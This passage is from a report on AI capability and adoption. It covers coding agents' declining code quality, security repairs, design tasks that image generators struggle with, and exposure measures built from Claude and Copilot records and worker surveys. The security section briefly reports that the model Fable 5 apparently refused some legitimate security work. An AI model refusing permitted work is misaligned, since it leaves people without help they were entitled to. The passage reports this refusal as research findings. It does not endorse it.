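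No agent met every requirement of any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 14.8 per cent of the 196 stages. To pass a stage, a program must still pass all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make it fail every later stage. That rule does not explain most of the failures, because GPT-5.5 passed only 28.1 per cent of stages even when the earlier tests did not count. It passed all the tests of the core functions described in the instructions in 66.8 per cent of stages. Many of the remaining failures were on cases that the instructions did not spell out.

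This skill has improved little in a year when others improved rapidly. In late November 2026 the best score was 16.3 per cent, from GPT-6 Astra, according to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. In Astra's code, 16 per cent of lines were redundant or duplicated, compared with 32 per cent in GPT-5.5's, but Astra passed hardly any more stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 human-written projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy, and twice as much of its complexity was in functions that were already complicated. Both problems tended to grow with each stage. Telling the agents to write clean code made the code better at first but did not slow its decline.

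Untidy code is a serious problem only if it makes later work harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' code has this effect. They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had an agent attempt each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. Across five coding systems and two underlying models, one of them DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

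Bugs that the agents had left behind caused most of the loss. In two-thirds of cases, the agent-written code they started from already failed an earlier test. When that code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, the agents did 2.7 points better than when they started from human code, a difference small enough to be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should check that existing code still works before they call a change finished.

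The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues followed only three changes, typically of 17 lines each, in projects that people had designed. In SlopCodeBench, an agent designs the whole program and extends it up to seven times, so bad structure has more time to cause problems. Neither study measured how much harder the code becomes for a human to read, which matters wherever a programmer still has to approve it.

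### Security and review

A program can do everything its user wants and still let an attacker in. In June 2026, Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs asked Claude Fable 5 to fix 200 real vulnerabilities (Compagna 2026). The repaired program worked in 59.8 per cent of cases, but only 19.0 per cent of the repairs passed the security tests. Some of the failures may be due to the model's safeguards rather than a lack of skill. When Fable 5.1 appeared in September, Kryukov and Petrov said that "it does security work now", which suggests that Fable 5 had refused some of it.

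Someone has to find such faults before users do, and there is more code to review as agents write more of it. Models can help when an expert has already written down what to look for. FrontierCode uses models to judge readability and style, and Ehrenberg reports that Senior SWE-Bench's judges agree well with human experts. But FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, much of it deciding which faults would matter. A programmer reviewing an agent's overnight work has no list of faults to check for. The automated judge of freelance projects was too generous, which is a reason not to leave that review to another model.

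### Whether a machine can check the result

One explanation for this pattern is that AI masters a task sooner when a machine can check the result. An agent that can run the check can detect a failed attempt and try again. Developers can also use the check in training, by rewarding the model each time it passes.

Video game decompilation in autumn 2026 supports the explanation. Hobbyists recover a game's source code from the finished program. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes this job as historically "brutally difficult" and now trivial for AI. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the new code must compile into an exact copy of the original program, so a computer can compare the two byte by byte. The site decomp.dev tracked these projects with progress bars that motivated contributors, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les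 décompilations, ferme son index*. The site announced in October that it was closing.

The check covers only part of what the hobbyists wanted. Code can match the original perfectly while its names and structure make no sense to a person. The announcement blamed AI for breaking "the community aspect" of the work, and VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) mentions "bad actors" who abused the open projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* blames "low-effort AI slop" for the damage.

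Two benchmarks in which AI agents rebuild existing programs suggest that agents need to be given tests they can run as they work. In MirrorCode, the agent can run its program against a set of visible tests as often as it likes, and Opus 4.7 succeeded on more than half the programs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the original program and its documentation, so it has to write its own tests. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program, and the best passed 95 per cent of the tests on only 3 per cent of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the programs differ and MirrorCode allows enormous budgets. But SlopCodeBench fits the same pattern. It is graded automatically, but the agents never see the tests, and their scores have barely changed.

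Language models have learned to do some kinds of writing that no program can check, so the lack of an automatic check does not by itself explain why other writing remains hard for them. Short commercial copy was among the first kinds of work they could do, although no program can verify that a slogan is good. Fine-tuned models also learned to imitate novelists without an automatic check on style. In both cases the models had a huge number of good examples to learn from, which can evidently take the place of a check.

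It is also hard to tell whether models do better on some tasks because the work can be checked or because the instructions are clear. Epoch AI notes that the original program, its documentation and the sample tests together give a precise specification, so a model that does well on MirrorCode may be benefiting from exact instructions. The checks can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the tests attached to real code changes are sometimes too strict, because they were written to check for one particular solution. Benchmarks are also easier to build for work that a machine can grade, so progress on other work is less likely to show up in a score.

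A better explanation is that tasks remain hard when a model has neither plenty of examples to imitate nor a check it can use as it works. Interviewing a reluctant source and choosing a design that will suit next year's requirements are both examples. But hard tasks can become easier. When maintainers write down what they would reject, they turn part of their judgement into a check that developers can use to train models. Code quality may therefore improve faster than the slow progress on SlopCodeBench suggests.

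Exposure scores don't reflect most of these differences. The table applies Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 rubric to seven tasks as worded here, so the classes are not their published labels. E1 means direct exposure, E2 means exposure that depends on additional software, and E0 means no exposure. Fixing a described bug and extending a program as its requirements change can fall into the same class, although the best models succeed about six times as often at fixing the bug.

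| Task | Class under the 2023 rubric | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short passage in a known author's style | E1 | Chakrabarty and Dhillon: experts chose AI in 17% of cases from a prompt, 62% after fine-tuning (2024 models) |
| Interview someone for original material | E0 in person, arguably E2 in writing | The blind comparisons supplied the content, so they did not test this |
| Fix a clearly described bug | E1, or E2 in a long program | Digital Applied: 95.0% (Fable 5, June 2026) |
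| Rebuild an existing program | E2 | The Decoder: 56% with visible tests (Opus 4.7, 2026) |
| Write a change that meets a project's standards | E1 or E2 | Snorkel AI: 39.3% (Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
| Extend a program as requirements change | E1 or E2 | Snorkel AI: 16.3% of stages (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |
| Repair a security flaw | E1 or E2 | Compagna: 19.0% (Fable 5, June 2026) |

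## Design tasks that remain hard for image generators

An image generator can produce what looks like a finished poster, but the headline, photograph and logo are all part of one flat picture, so a designer can't move the logo separately. Language models produce ordinary text and code, which writers and programmers can edit one word or line at a time. Image generators therefore help most early in a commission, when a client wants something to look at, and least at the end, when a printer or web developer needs a file.

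### How a generator makes and changes a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to millions of pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the written description. Many models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size.

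Editing usually works the same way, except that the model also receives the old picture. It generates the whole image again, including the parts that should stay the same. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of a single edit redrawing the entire scene.

A working design file keeps each element as a separate object with its own position, colour and typeface, so a designer can correct a phone number in seconds. In a generated picture, the phone number is a patch of pixels, so someone has to paint over it or regenerate the picture.

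Early image generators were known for six-fingered hands and gibberish signs. *UltraText Bench* (2026) suggests several reasons for the bad lettering. A slightly misshapen leaf still looks like a leaf, but one wrong digit changes a price. Compression can also lose thin strokes, and models often process prompts as chunks of words rather than single letters. Lettering has since improved. On prompts with a lot of text, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 37.9 out of 100, and its 2026 successor, GPT Image 2, scored 99.4.

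### Brief and first concepts

A brief usually explains what a design is for and leaves its appearance open, so someone has to work out what to draw. Language models can do part of this. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested image models on 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst met every requirement on 14.9 per cent of the prompts, and on 33.0 per cent when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote them first. The gain was largest on prompts that required a calculation, where success rose from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent, presumably because the language model did the calculation and put the result in the prompt.

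Longer prompts alone help much less. In *LogicVal* (2026), more detailed prompts raised GPT-Image-2's success rate only from 58 to 61 per cent. The reasoning is the useful part of the rewriting, and a designer given a vague brief has to do the same kind.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared designs from six image models with the winners of two design awards. A language model wrote a brief for each of 403 winning works, describing its purpose but generally not its look. Each image model then produced one design per brief, and the same language model scored all the designs, including the winners, without labels showing which had won.

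All six models beat the winning posters on visual organisation, by 5.8 to 12.8 points out of 100, but fell short of them on originality, by 5.8 to 15.7 points. The models' posters tended to use more familiar ideas.

ArtArk was the only model with a higher overall average than the winners, and the project's code is in a repository under ArtArk's name. The lead is small, and on the posters it disappears if originality's share of the score is raised from 30 per cent to more than about 43. The judge may also favour conventional layouts that a jury of designers would find dull. It gave 67.0 to a winning poster for a swimming parade in Vienna and 82.5 to ArtArk's version.

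A local shop may be happy with a conventional layout. Even for a more demanding client, a designer can generate thirty concepts in an afternoon and discard all but two. A bad concept does little harm at this stage because nobody has to correct it.

### Exact words, numbers and positions

Once the client has chosen a concept, the details have to be right. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 specifications for posters, slides, screen layouts and other images with text. On English prompts, GPT-Image-2 scored 97.7 out of 100 for well-formed letters, 97.0 for layout and style, and 99.0 for preserving the meaning, but only 70.8 for reproducing the complete text accurately.

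That is far below the 99.4 in *UltraText Bench*, mainly because the two tests measure different things. TextCanvasBench transcribes the text in the picture and deducts points for wrong, missing and extra text, although some of those errors may come from the transcription. UltraText Bench uses a model's overall rating, and at least one image with top marks had damaged small characters. Neither score is the percentage of posters a client could print.

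Some mistakes are easy to miss because the lettering looks perfect. Seedream 5.0 Pro, made by ByteDance, changed a storage device's capacity from 2 TB to 2 KB. When a menu had to hold more text, it changed a price "per skewer" to one "per portion". In a separate check, GPT-Image-2 preserved 189 of 192 key facts. At that rate, a price list with 64 items could have one wrong, so someone still has to proofread it.

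Charts are riskier because both the shapes and the labels have to be right. *IGenBench* (January 2026) found that ten leading models were better at producing attractive layouts, titles and decoration than at showing the data correctly.

Image generators are still surprisingly weak at counting. A typical prompt in *LogicVal* asks for five objects, at least two of them red. GPT-Image-2 succeeded 58 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent when the total number of objects did not matter. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which *LogicVal* lists as Gemini-3-Pro-Image, succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the total mattered and 89 per cent when it did not, so the weakness is not inherent to the technology.

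Larger numbers are harder. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, offer a partial explanation, which is that objects compete for space and merge. If a model places *n* objects at random among *M* possible positions, the expected number lost to overlap is roughly

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

as long as *n* is small compared with *M*. With 100 positions, 10 objects lose about 0.4 on average and 30 lose about 4, so three times as many objects produce about nine times the loss. Prompts that asked for a grid gave better results than those that asked for a random arrangement, which fits the explanation without proving it. Some of the commercial results are old, since the OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025.

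A designer can often avoid the problem. If a catalogue page needs 24 bottles, it is easier to generate one bottle and place 24 copies of it in a layout program. That does not work for a crowd or a heap of fruit, where the objects overlap and should all look different.

Image generators also have trouble with spatial instructions. One prompt in *GenOlympiad* is for a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. On spatial and three-dimensional prompts, such as those requiring strict perspective, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst fully succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time and Nano Banana Pro 11.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the models would succeed more often on ordinary commissions.

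### Revisions

Clients rarely approve the first version, and each revision may also change parts of the image they didn't ask to change. *MTEdit* (2026) tested models on series of eight edits and rated, from 0 to 10, how well each model preserved the rest of the picture. Nano Banana Pro's score fell from 9.79 on the first edit to 7.51 on the eighth, and GPT Image 2's fell from 8.72 to 5.81.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because a series that fails badly at one step gets zero for all later steps. The rule is reasonable, since a client would not want further changes to a ruined picture, but it means the averages combine good series with complete failures. Visual quality changed little, with Nano Banana Pro's score slipping only from 4.17 to 4.05 out of 5.

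One remedy is a mask, which limits the edit to a chosen area. But in 48 per cent of edits, masking alone with an automatic mask still changed a face or text that should have stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues added separate checks for progress, unwanted change and quality, and rejected any edit that failed one. This cut these unwanted changes to 2 per cent, but only 53 per cent of the edits succeeded within the constraints. A designer would have to redo the others or make them by hand.

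Image generators can now make many single edits while leaving the rest of the picture almost intact, and working out what the edit should be has become the harder part. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 58 systems on 1,000 edits that required some reasoning, such as showing how an object will look later. The best system, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, fully solved 56.6 per cent. It solved only 27.0 per cent of the edits that required logic, as in puzzles and diagrams.

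### The same character, product and brand

A campaign may need the same mascot on a poster, a packet and twenty social media posts. A generator that makes each picture separately must reproduce the mascot each time, and small differences accumulate. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation through Identity Memory* (2026) describes a method that tries to reduce these differences by carrying information about a character from one frame to the next. Researchers lack a standard test for the problem, according to the paper, so progress is hard to measure.

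Image generators do better when given reference pictures. In *MIEScore* (2026), GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro were the strongest at edits that combine several source images, which a designer might use to put a photographed product into a new setting. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) found that generated images followed instructions better in campaigns with reference images than in those that described the brand only in words.

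In that work, campaign images met 90 per cent of the requirements for what to include and 92 per cent of those for what to avoid. At a 90 per cent rate, an image would break about three rules in a thirty-rule brand guide, and any of those could be the rule that sets the company's shade of blue. Storyboards, which need several consistent frames, did slightly worse.

### Files for print, screen and three dimensions

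*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 49 tasks based on layered templates from a commercial design platform. It classed 2 tasks as mostly solved, 25 as partly solved and 22 as unsolved. Both mostly solved tasks involved recognising which templates belong together. The unsolved ones included completing a partial layout, putting animation frames in order, and writing vector graphics from a description. Vector files store shapes as lines and curves, so a logo stays sharp at any size. The models' vector graphics were schematic and did not follow the description faithfully.

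The results date from April and cover models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-Image-1.5, so newer systems may do better. Some of the tasks are also harder than the equivalent job in a design office. For example, the models identified the right typeface from 167 possibilities only 23.7 per cent of the time, but an agent that opens the original file in design software can look it up instead of guessing from the letter shapes.

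Deganutti and colleagues set their pass marks with design experts, because even an error of a few pixels usually needs correction by hand. They argue that an almost correct suggestion is often worse than none, since the designer has to find the error before fixing it. This argument is convincing for production files but much weaker for early concepts. Deganutti and colleagues had not yet finished measuring how well human designers do on the same tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not use human designers as judges, so these tests give little evidence about how much time the tools save a working designer.

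Agents that write code avoid some of the limits of picture generation. *DesignAsCode* (2026) describes a system that produces designs in HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages, with text and images as separate elements, so a designer can change the headline without touching the photograph. In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-6 Astra wrote code for its pictures and met every requirement on 40.5 per cent of the prompts, compared with 23.9 per cent for the best image generator, Nano Banana Pro. Its pictures scored lower for aesthetics, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst.

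Combining an image generator with exact drawing commands can work better than using either alone. Yang and colleagues built an agent that plans an edit, chooses between an image generator and drawing commands, which leave all other pixels unchanged, and checks the result. The agent solved 48.0 per cent of the edits, while its image generator, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, solved only 12.9 per cent by itself. On logic, the agent beat every other system with English instructions, but four image generators did better than it with Chinese instructions.

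Print has requirements that don't show on a screen. An A2 poster at 300 dots per inch needs about 4,961 by 7,016 pixels, while a square picture of 4,096 pixels a side would print at only about 35 centimetres a side. Software can enlarge the picture, and a designer can set the text separately so that it stays sharp. The printer may also need the file in ink colours instead of screen colours, with extra image beyond the edge where the paper will be cut.

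Part of accessibility is easy to automate, because a program can measure whether text stands out enough from its background. But a screen reader, which reads a page aloud to blind users, needs real text or a written description, and a flat picture contains neither. Deganutti and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully cover accessibility or specialised work such as packaging.

A picture can also make it seem that a usable three-dimensional model exists when it doesn't, as GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom did in the Remote Labor Index. An agent can make a proper model with design software, but only if it uses the software well.

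### Who owns the result

Legal limits can make a generated picture less valuable to a buyer, even when it is good enough to use. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that written prompts alone do not give users enough control over a generated picture to count as its authors. A company that buys a mascot made this way may therefore be unable to use copyright to stop a competitor from copying it. If a designer creatively changes or arranges the output, copyright can cover that human contribution. Providers' terms also differ on commercial use and on who pays if a rights holder sues.

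Logos carry the opposite risk, that the generator copies someone else's. *DOGS* (2026) measured how often different methods reproduced a particular trademark. They did so most often when the prompt named the brand and almost never when it described only the design. The DOGS system accepts only approved design terms, so brand names never reach the generator, and it reproduced the trademark at a rate of about 0.02 throughout. Because the test checks for one known trademark at a time, it could miss a resemblance to another company's logo. A designer would still need to search for similar marks before a client registered the new logo.

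### Why a designer's score may rest on the writing

Because most of the indices that BLS combines leave out image and video generation, they capture help with a designer's emails, briefs and captions better than help with pictures. Suppose a designer's 40-hour week consists of 8 hours of writing and correspondence, 12 hours of making and editing pictures, 12 hours of layout and 8 hours of preparing production files. If AI could halve the time for everything except the production files, an index weighted by hours would give three different scores, depending on what its raters considered:

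- Language models used only for writing: 20 per cent
- Image generators as well: 50 per cent
- Agents that write layout code as well: 80 per cent

The third score shows that the categories "language model" and "image generator" now overlap. GPT-6 Astra makes pictures by writing code, so an index of language models could include layout. Raters in 2023 would have had little reason to consider this, so their scores for designers are probably too low.

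Adding image generation to an index does not solve the problem if the index treats all visual work alike. Under the 2023 rubric, class E3 can cover both the first sketch of a package and its thirtieth revision, although a generator is much more useful for the sketch. The separate image-generation index from 2023 does not rate how well the technology works, so its score would be the same whether a generator could produce a print-ready file for a poster or only a picture of it.

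## Checking the scores against actual use of AI at work

One way to check exposure ratings is to see whether people use AI for the tasks that raters marked as exposed. AI companies record what people ask their systems to do, but these records rarely show the person's job. Surveys can cover both workers' jobs and their use of AI, but on a much smaller scale. Both kinds of evidence suggest that the ratings are a fair guide to which kinds of work people use AI for, but a poor one to whether a particular worker uses it.

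### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, ask how many of the tasks that a language model could speed up already appear in records of Claude's use at work. Both work at Anthropic. Their records, from August and November 2025, cover conversations with Claude and requests that other companies' software sends to it automatically. They calculate an occupation's observed exposure in four steps:

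1. They match work-related uses of Claude to O*NET tasks and keep each task with at least 100 recorded uses, about 0.0025 per cent of the traffic.
2. They drop any task that the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues treat as unexposed.
3. They give a task full weight if Claude does it in a fully automated way, and half weight if people only use Claude to help them. Mixed use gets a weight in between.
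4. They average the results over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of working time that each task takes.

Mouchel and colleagues write the first three steps as a formula for the score *r* of task *i*, where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, β is the 2023 rating and α is the weight for automation, between 0.5 and 1:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{uses}_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times \alpha_i$$

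Suppose a copywriter spends half the week drafting copy, a fifth editing it, a fifth presenting drafts to clients and a tenth visiting clients' shops. In the records, companies have Claude draft copy automatically, which counts in full, and people get its help with editing, which counts as half. Presentations count as zero because they appear fewer than 100 times, and so do the visits, because the 2023 raters marked them as unexposed. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, or 60 per cent. If people got help with drafting instead of handing it over, the score would be 35 per cent, even though they would be using Claude for the same tasks.

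A task above the minimum counts the same whether it has 100 recorded uses or 100,000. The 75 per cent score for computer programmers therefore does not mean three-quarters of programmers use Claude. Data entry keyers score 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations that score zero.

Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33 per cent, compared with 94 per cent on the theoretical measure. Massenkoff and McCrory take gaps like this as evidence that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. They suggest that legal limits and the need for special software and human checks slow its spread. For example, the 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but no such use appears in Claude's records.

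But part of the gap comes from the method. If people used Claude for every task in the group but only as an aid, the group would score 50 per cent. Work that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot doesn't count, and a rare task may never reach 100 uses. AI may therefore be used in more computer work than the 33 per cent figure suggests.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves a judgement call, such as how much more weight to give automation than assistance. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little, but all the alternatives still rely on data from the same company's users.

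### Microsoft's applicability score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The study matched each conversation to any of 332 work activities that many occupations share, rather than to tasks specific to one occupation.

Tomlinson and colleagues also separated what the user wanted from what the AI did. If someone asks why a printer keeps jamming, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI's action is to explain something. The two sets of activities had nothing in common in 40 per cent of conversations. A job can therefore score higher for user goals than for AI actions, or the reverse. Media jobs scored relatively high for AI actions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people in those jobs may hand over more tasks.

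An occupation's score on the user's side is:

$$a = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_j$$

Here *f* is an activity's share of all recorded activity, which must be at least 0.05 per cent. The completion rate *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished what the user asked for, and *s* is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight *w* is the activity's importance in the occupation. The score for the AI's side is calculated in much the same way, and the final score is the average of the two.

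Suppose a job consists of two equally important activities. Copilot completes the first in 80 per cent of conversations and covers a moderate part of it in 60 per cent. The second hardly ever appears, so it adds nothing to the score, which is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Scores are low because they multiply several fractions, and they depend on how often the researchers require an activity to appear before it counts. They are therefore useful for comparing occupations but do not measure shares of work.

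Media and communication workers, who include writers, averaged 0.38, the highest of any group. Computer occupations averaged 0.29, and art and design workers 0.20. The designers' score is probably out of date, because creating images was one of the things Copilot did worst in 2024.

Unlike Anthropic's measure, this one includes an estimate of whether the AI succeeded. A language model produced the estimate, but the results were similar to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Matching conversations to activities was less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between the model and people.

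*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classification to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace product. An estimated 82 to 89 per cent of Copilot use is for work, compared with 27 per cent for ChatGPT. In a separate sample of prompts, editing text made up almost a quarter of all use. Some office work, including documenting and recording information, was rarer than its share of the labour market would suggest. The data leave out AI features inside programs, such as the button that summarises an email thread in Outlook, so some of the missing work may be happening there.

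### What conversation records miss

The people who use a particular AI product are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use, but 3.4 per cent of US employment. Food preparation workers are 8.8 per cent of the workforce and account for 0.7 per cent of conversations. The minimum of 100 uses reduces the effect of this imbalance on the scores, because once a coding task reaches it, more conversations do not raise a programmer's score. Some of the effect remains, because a task is more likely to reach the minimum if many of the people who do it use Claude.

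The mix of users also changes. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to new kinds of users, since Anthropic launched a coding tool and changed its prices during that time. A rise in an occupation's score may therefore mean that its workers have started using Claude, even if Claude has not become better at their work.

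Yin and Ogut propose replacing each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. This moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking and drops statistical assistants 340 places. But it also introduces a bias towards large occupations. Cashiers probably rank high more because there are so many of them than because AI can do their work.

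Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that not knowing users' occupations also distorts the results. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 per cent of chats are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Many other workers edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document or a research report. The classifier has only the editing to go on, so it assigns the general label.

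This matters for writers and programmers because their ordinary work has these same general labels. A biologist who asks for a short script can raise the score for programmers, and a shopkeeper's request for a slogan can be counted as a copywriter's. The records probably overstate how much writers and programmers themselves use AI, although they may describe quite well what AI can do with such work.

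The number of conversations about a task is also a poor measure of how many workers use AI for it. Bick and colleagues break the number down into how common the task is, the share of workers who use AI for it, and the number of conversations each user needs. Suppose 1,000 people do each of two tasks. If 10 per cent use AI for the first and need 20 conversations each, while 50 per cent use it for the second and need 4 each, the records contain 2,000 conversations for each task.

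Anthropic filters tasks by the 2023 ratings, so observed exposure also agrees with those ratings partly by design. The filter has removed little so far, because only 3 per cent of recorded Claude use involves tasks that the ratings treat as unexposed. It will leave out more real use as AI becomes able to do work that the raters ruled out in 2023.

Microsoft's score has no such filter, so it is a better check. Its correlation with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues is 0.73 across occupations. Both measures rely on O*NET's job descriptions, so they could share some errors, but the 2023 raters evidently had a reasonable idea of where people would find AI useful.

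### A survey of workers

Bick and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown occupations by asking workers directly. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with 13,920 employed respondents in the occupational data. Respondents gave their job title and then saw up to ten of the most important O*NET work activities for that occupation. They marked the activities they personally did, and those who used generative AI at work also marked the ones they regularly used it for.

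The respondents came from a commercial panel that recruits online, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match official statistics, and their figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that recruited people by postal address. But the survey probably missed some AI use, because people may not notice AI built into their ordinary software. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound.

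By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Over the four rounds, the figure was 81 per cent for computer programmers, 79 per cent for software developers and 80 per cent for public relations specialists, some of whose work resembles copywriting. Writers and graphic designers were not among the ten occupations with the highest rates, all above 78 per cent.

Use was much lower for individual activities, a pattern Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow". Among workers who design websites or web applications, 55 per cent used AI for that work, and 45 per cent of those who edit written material used it for editing. The share was above half for fewer than 3 per cent of activities and above 70 per cent for none. In about 60 per cent of occupations, weighted by size, fewer than half of the workers used AI at all.

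They also tested how well older exposure scores predict these rates. The table shows the share of the variation in AI use that each score explains. For Eloundou and colleagues, it uses the scores assigned by GPT-4.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across work activities |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, abilities | 52.9% | Not tested |
| Eloundou and colleagues, software counted in full | 49.6% | 43.9% |
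| Eloundou and colleagues, software at half weight | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Webb, patents | 22.8% | Not tested |
| Eloundou and colleagues, direct exposure only | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, suitability for machine learning | 0.6% | Not tested |

The best scores explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, but direct exposure explains almost none. One explanation is that developers have since built the software that the raters had to imagine. Another is that the direct exposure ratings were poor from the start, since GPT-4 and people barely agreed on them.

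Predicting which individual workers use AI is much harder. Even a worker's exact occupation explains only 18 per cent of the variation in use, and the best exposure scores explain 8 to 9 per cent.

The largest errors include clerical jobs, where people use AI far less than their exposure scores suggest. The scores predict that 54 per cent of receptionists use it, but only 8 per cent do. In other jobs, reported use is higher than predicted, and some of these figures are harder to believe, such as 61 per cent for construction equipment operators and 49 per cent for laundry workers. Bick and colleagues point to the autonomy of many workers in these under-predicted jobs. But their results include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

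Customer service representatives and data entry keyers have the second- and third-highest observed exposure in Anthropic's records, but in the survey only 30 per cent and 27 per cent of people in those jobs use AI. Both findings can be true. Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly see the main tasks of customer service in requests that companies' software sends to Claude. When a company has Claude answer its customers, that use appears in the records even if no representative uses AI, and a survey of representatives would miss it. Surveys are therefore better at finding AI that helps workers than AI that does the work in their place.

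### Hard tasks or slow adoption

If few people use AI for a task that raters marked as exposed, the raters may have been wrong about what AI can do, or workers may not have adopted it yet. Bick and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model in which worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if the gain in productivity exceeds the cost of adopting it:

$$g_t > \mu_t + \xi_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The gain is *g*, and the cost has three parts. μ stands for obstacles that affect everyone who does the task, such as confidential data, and ξ for a worker's own inexperience or reluctance. ε covers everything else, such as a person finding AI easy to use for code but not for brainstorming. Low use can result from a small gain or a high cost, and the share of workers using AI is not enough to tell which.

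Differences between people who do the same work are more informative. If AI were no good at a task, hardly anyone would keep using it for that. In the survey, the activity a worker was doing explained 11 per cent of the variation in AI use, while the activity and the individual worker together explained 44 per cent. Age, education, sex and race accounted for little of the increase. Some of it may come from how people answer surveys, since a respondent who ticks many boxes will appear to use AI for everything. Differences in employers' rules may also contribute. But the result is hard to explain if the difficulty of the tasks is the main obstacle to using AI.

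Editing text according to instructions, for example, was one of the rubric's clearest cases of direct exposure in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Yet more than half of the workers who edit written material don't regularly use AI for it. Some may have standards that a model cannot meet, but slow adoption or a preference for doing the work themselves probably explains more of the gap between exposure and use.

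Bick and colleagues think experience with AI on one task makes it easier to try it on others. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, or about 9 per cent of the average number of tasks people do. Enthusiasts may start earlier and also use AI more, so the researchers also predicted each worker's use from how common AI was among other people doing the same tasks. By this method, using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raised the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. When they compared only workers in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

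If people use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it, their use should increase over time. More people use AI at work now than in 2024, but the average time users spend with it each week has stayed about the same since late that year. This does not rule out an effect of experience, because new users may use AI less and pull the average down.

Adoption also cannot explain some differences in AI use between tasks. None of the respondents who drive trucks or collect specimens from patients used AI for those activities, and more experience with chatbots would not change that. For medical records and compliance checks, the obstacle may be privacy or liability, so use could stay low even if AI did the work perfectly.

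The effort of getting started is now a weak explanation for why programmers don't use AI for some tasks, since four in five already use it. If a programmer has AI write code every day but still designs the system without it, the likelier reasons are that AI helps less with design or that something about that particular task gets in the way. Test results support the first reason, because coding agents are much worse at extending a program as its requirements change than at fixing a clearly described bug. Low use by people who already rely on AI for other tasks is therefore better evidence that a task is hard for AI than low use by people who have never tried it.

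## Why the same score can go with more jobs or fewer

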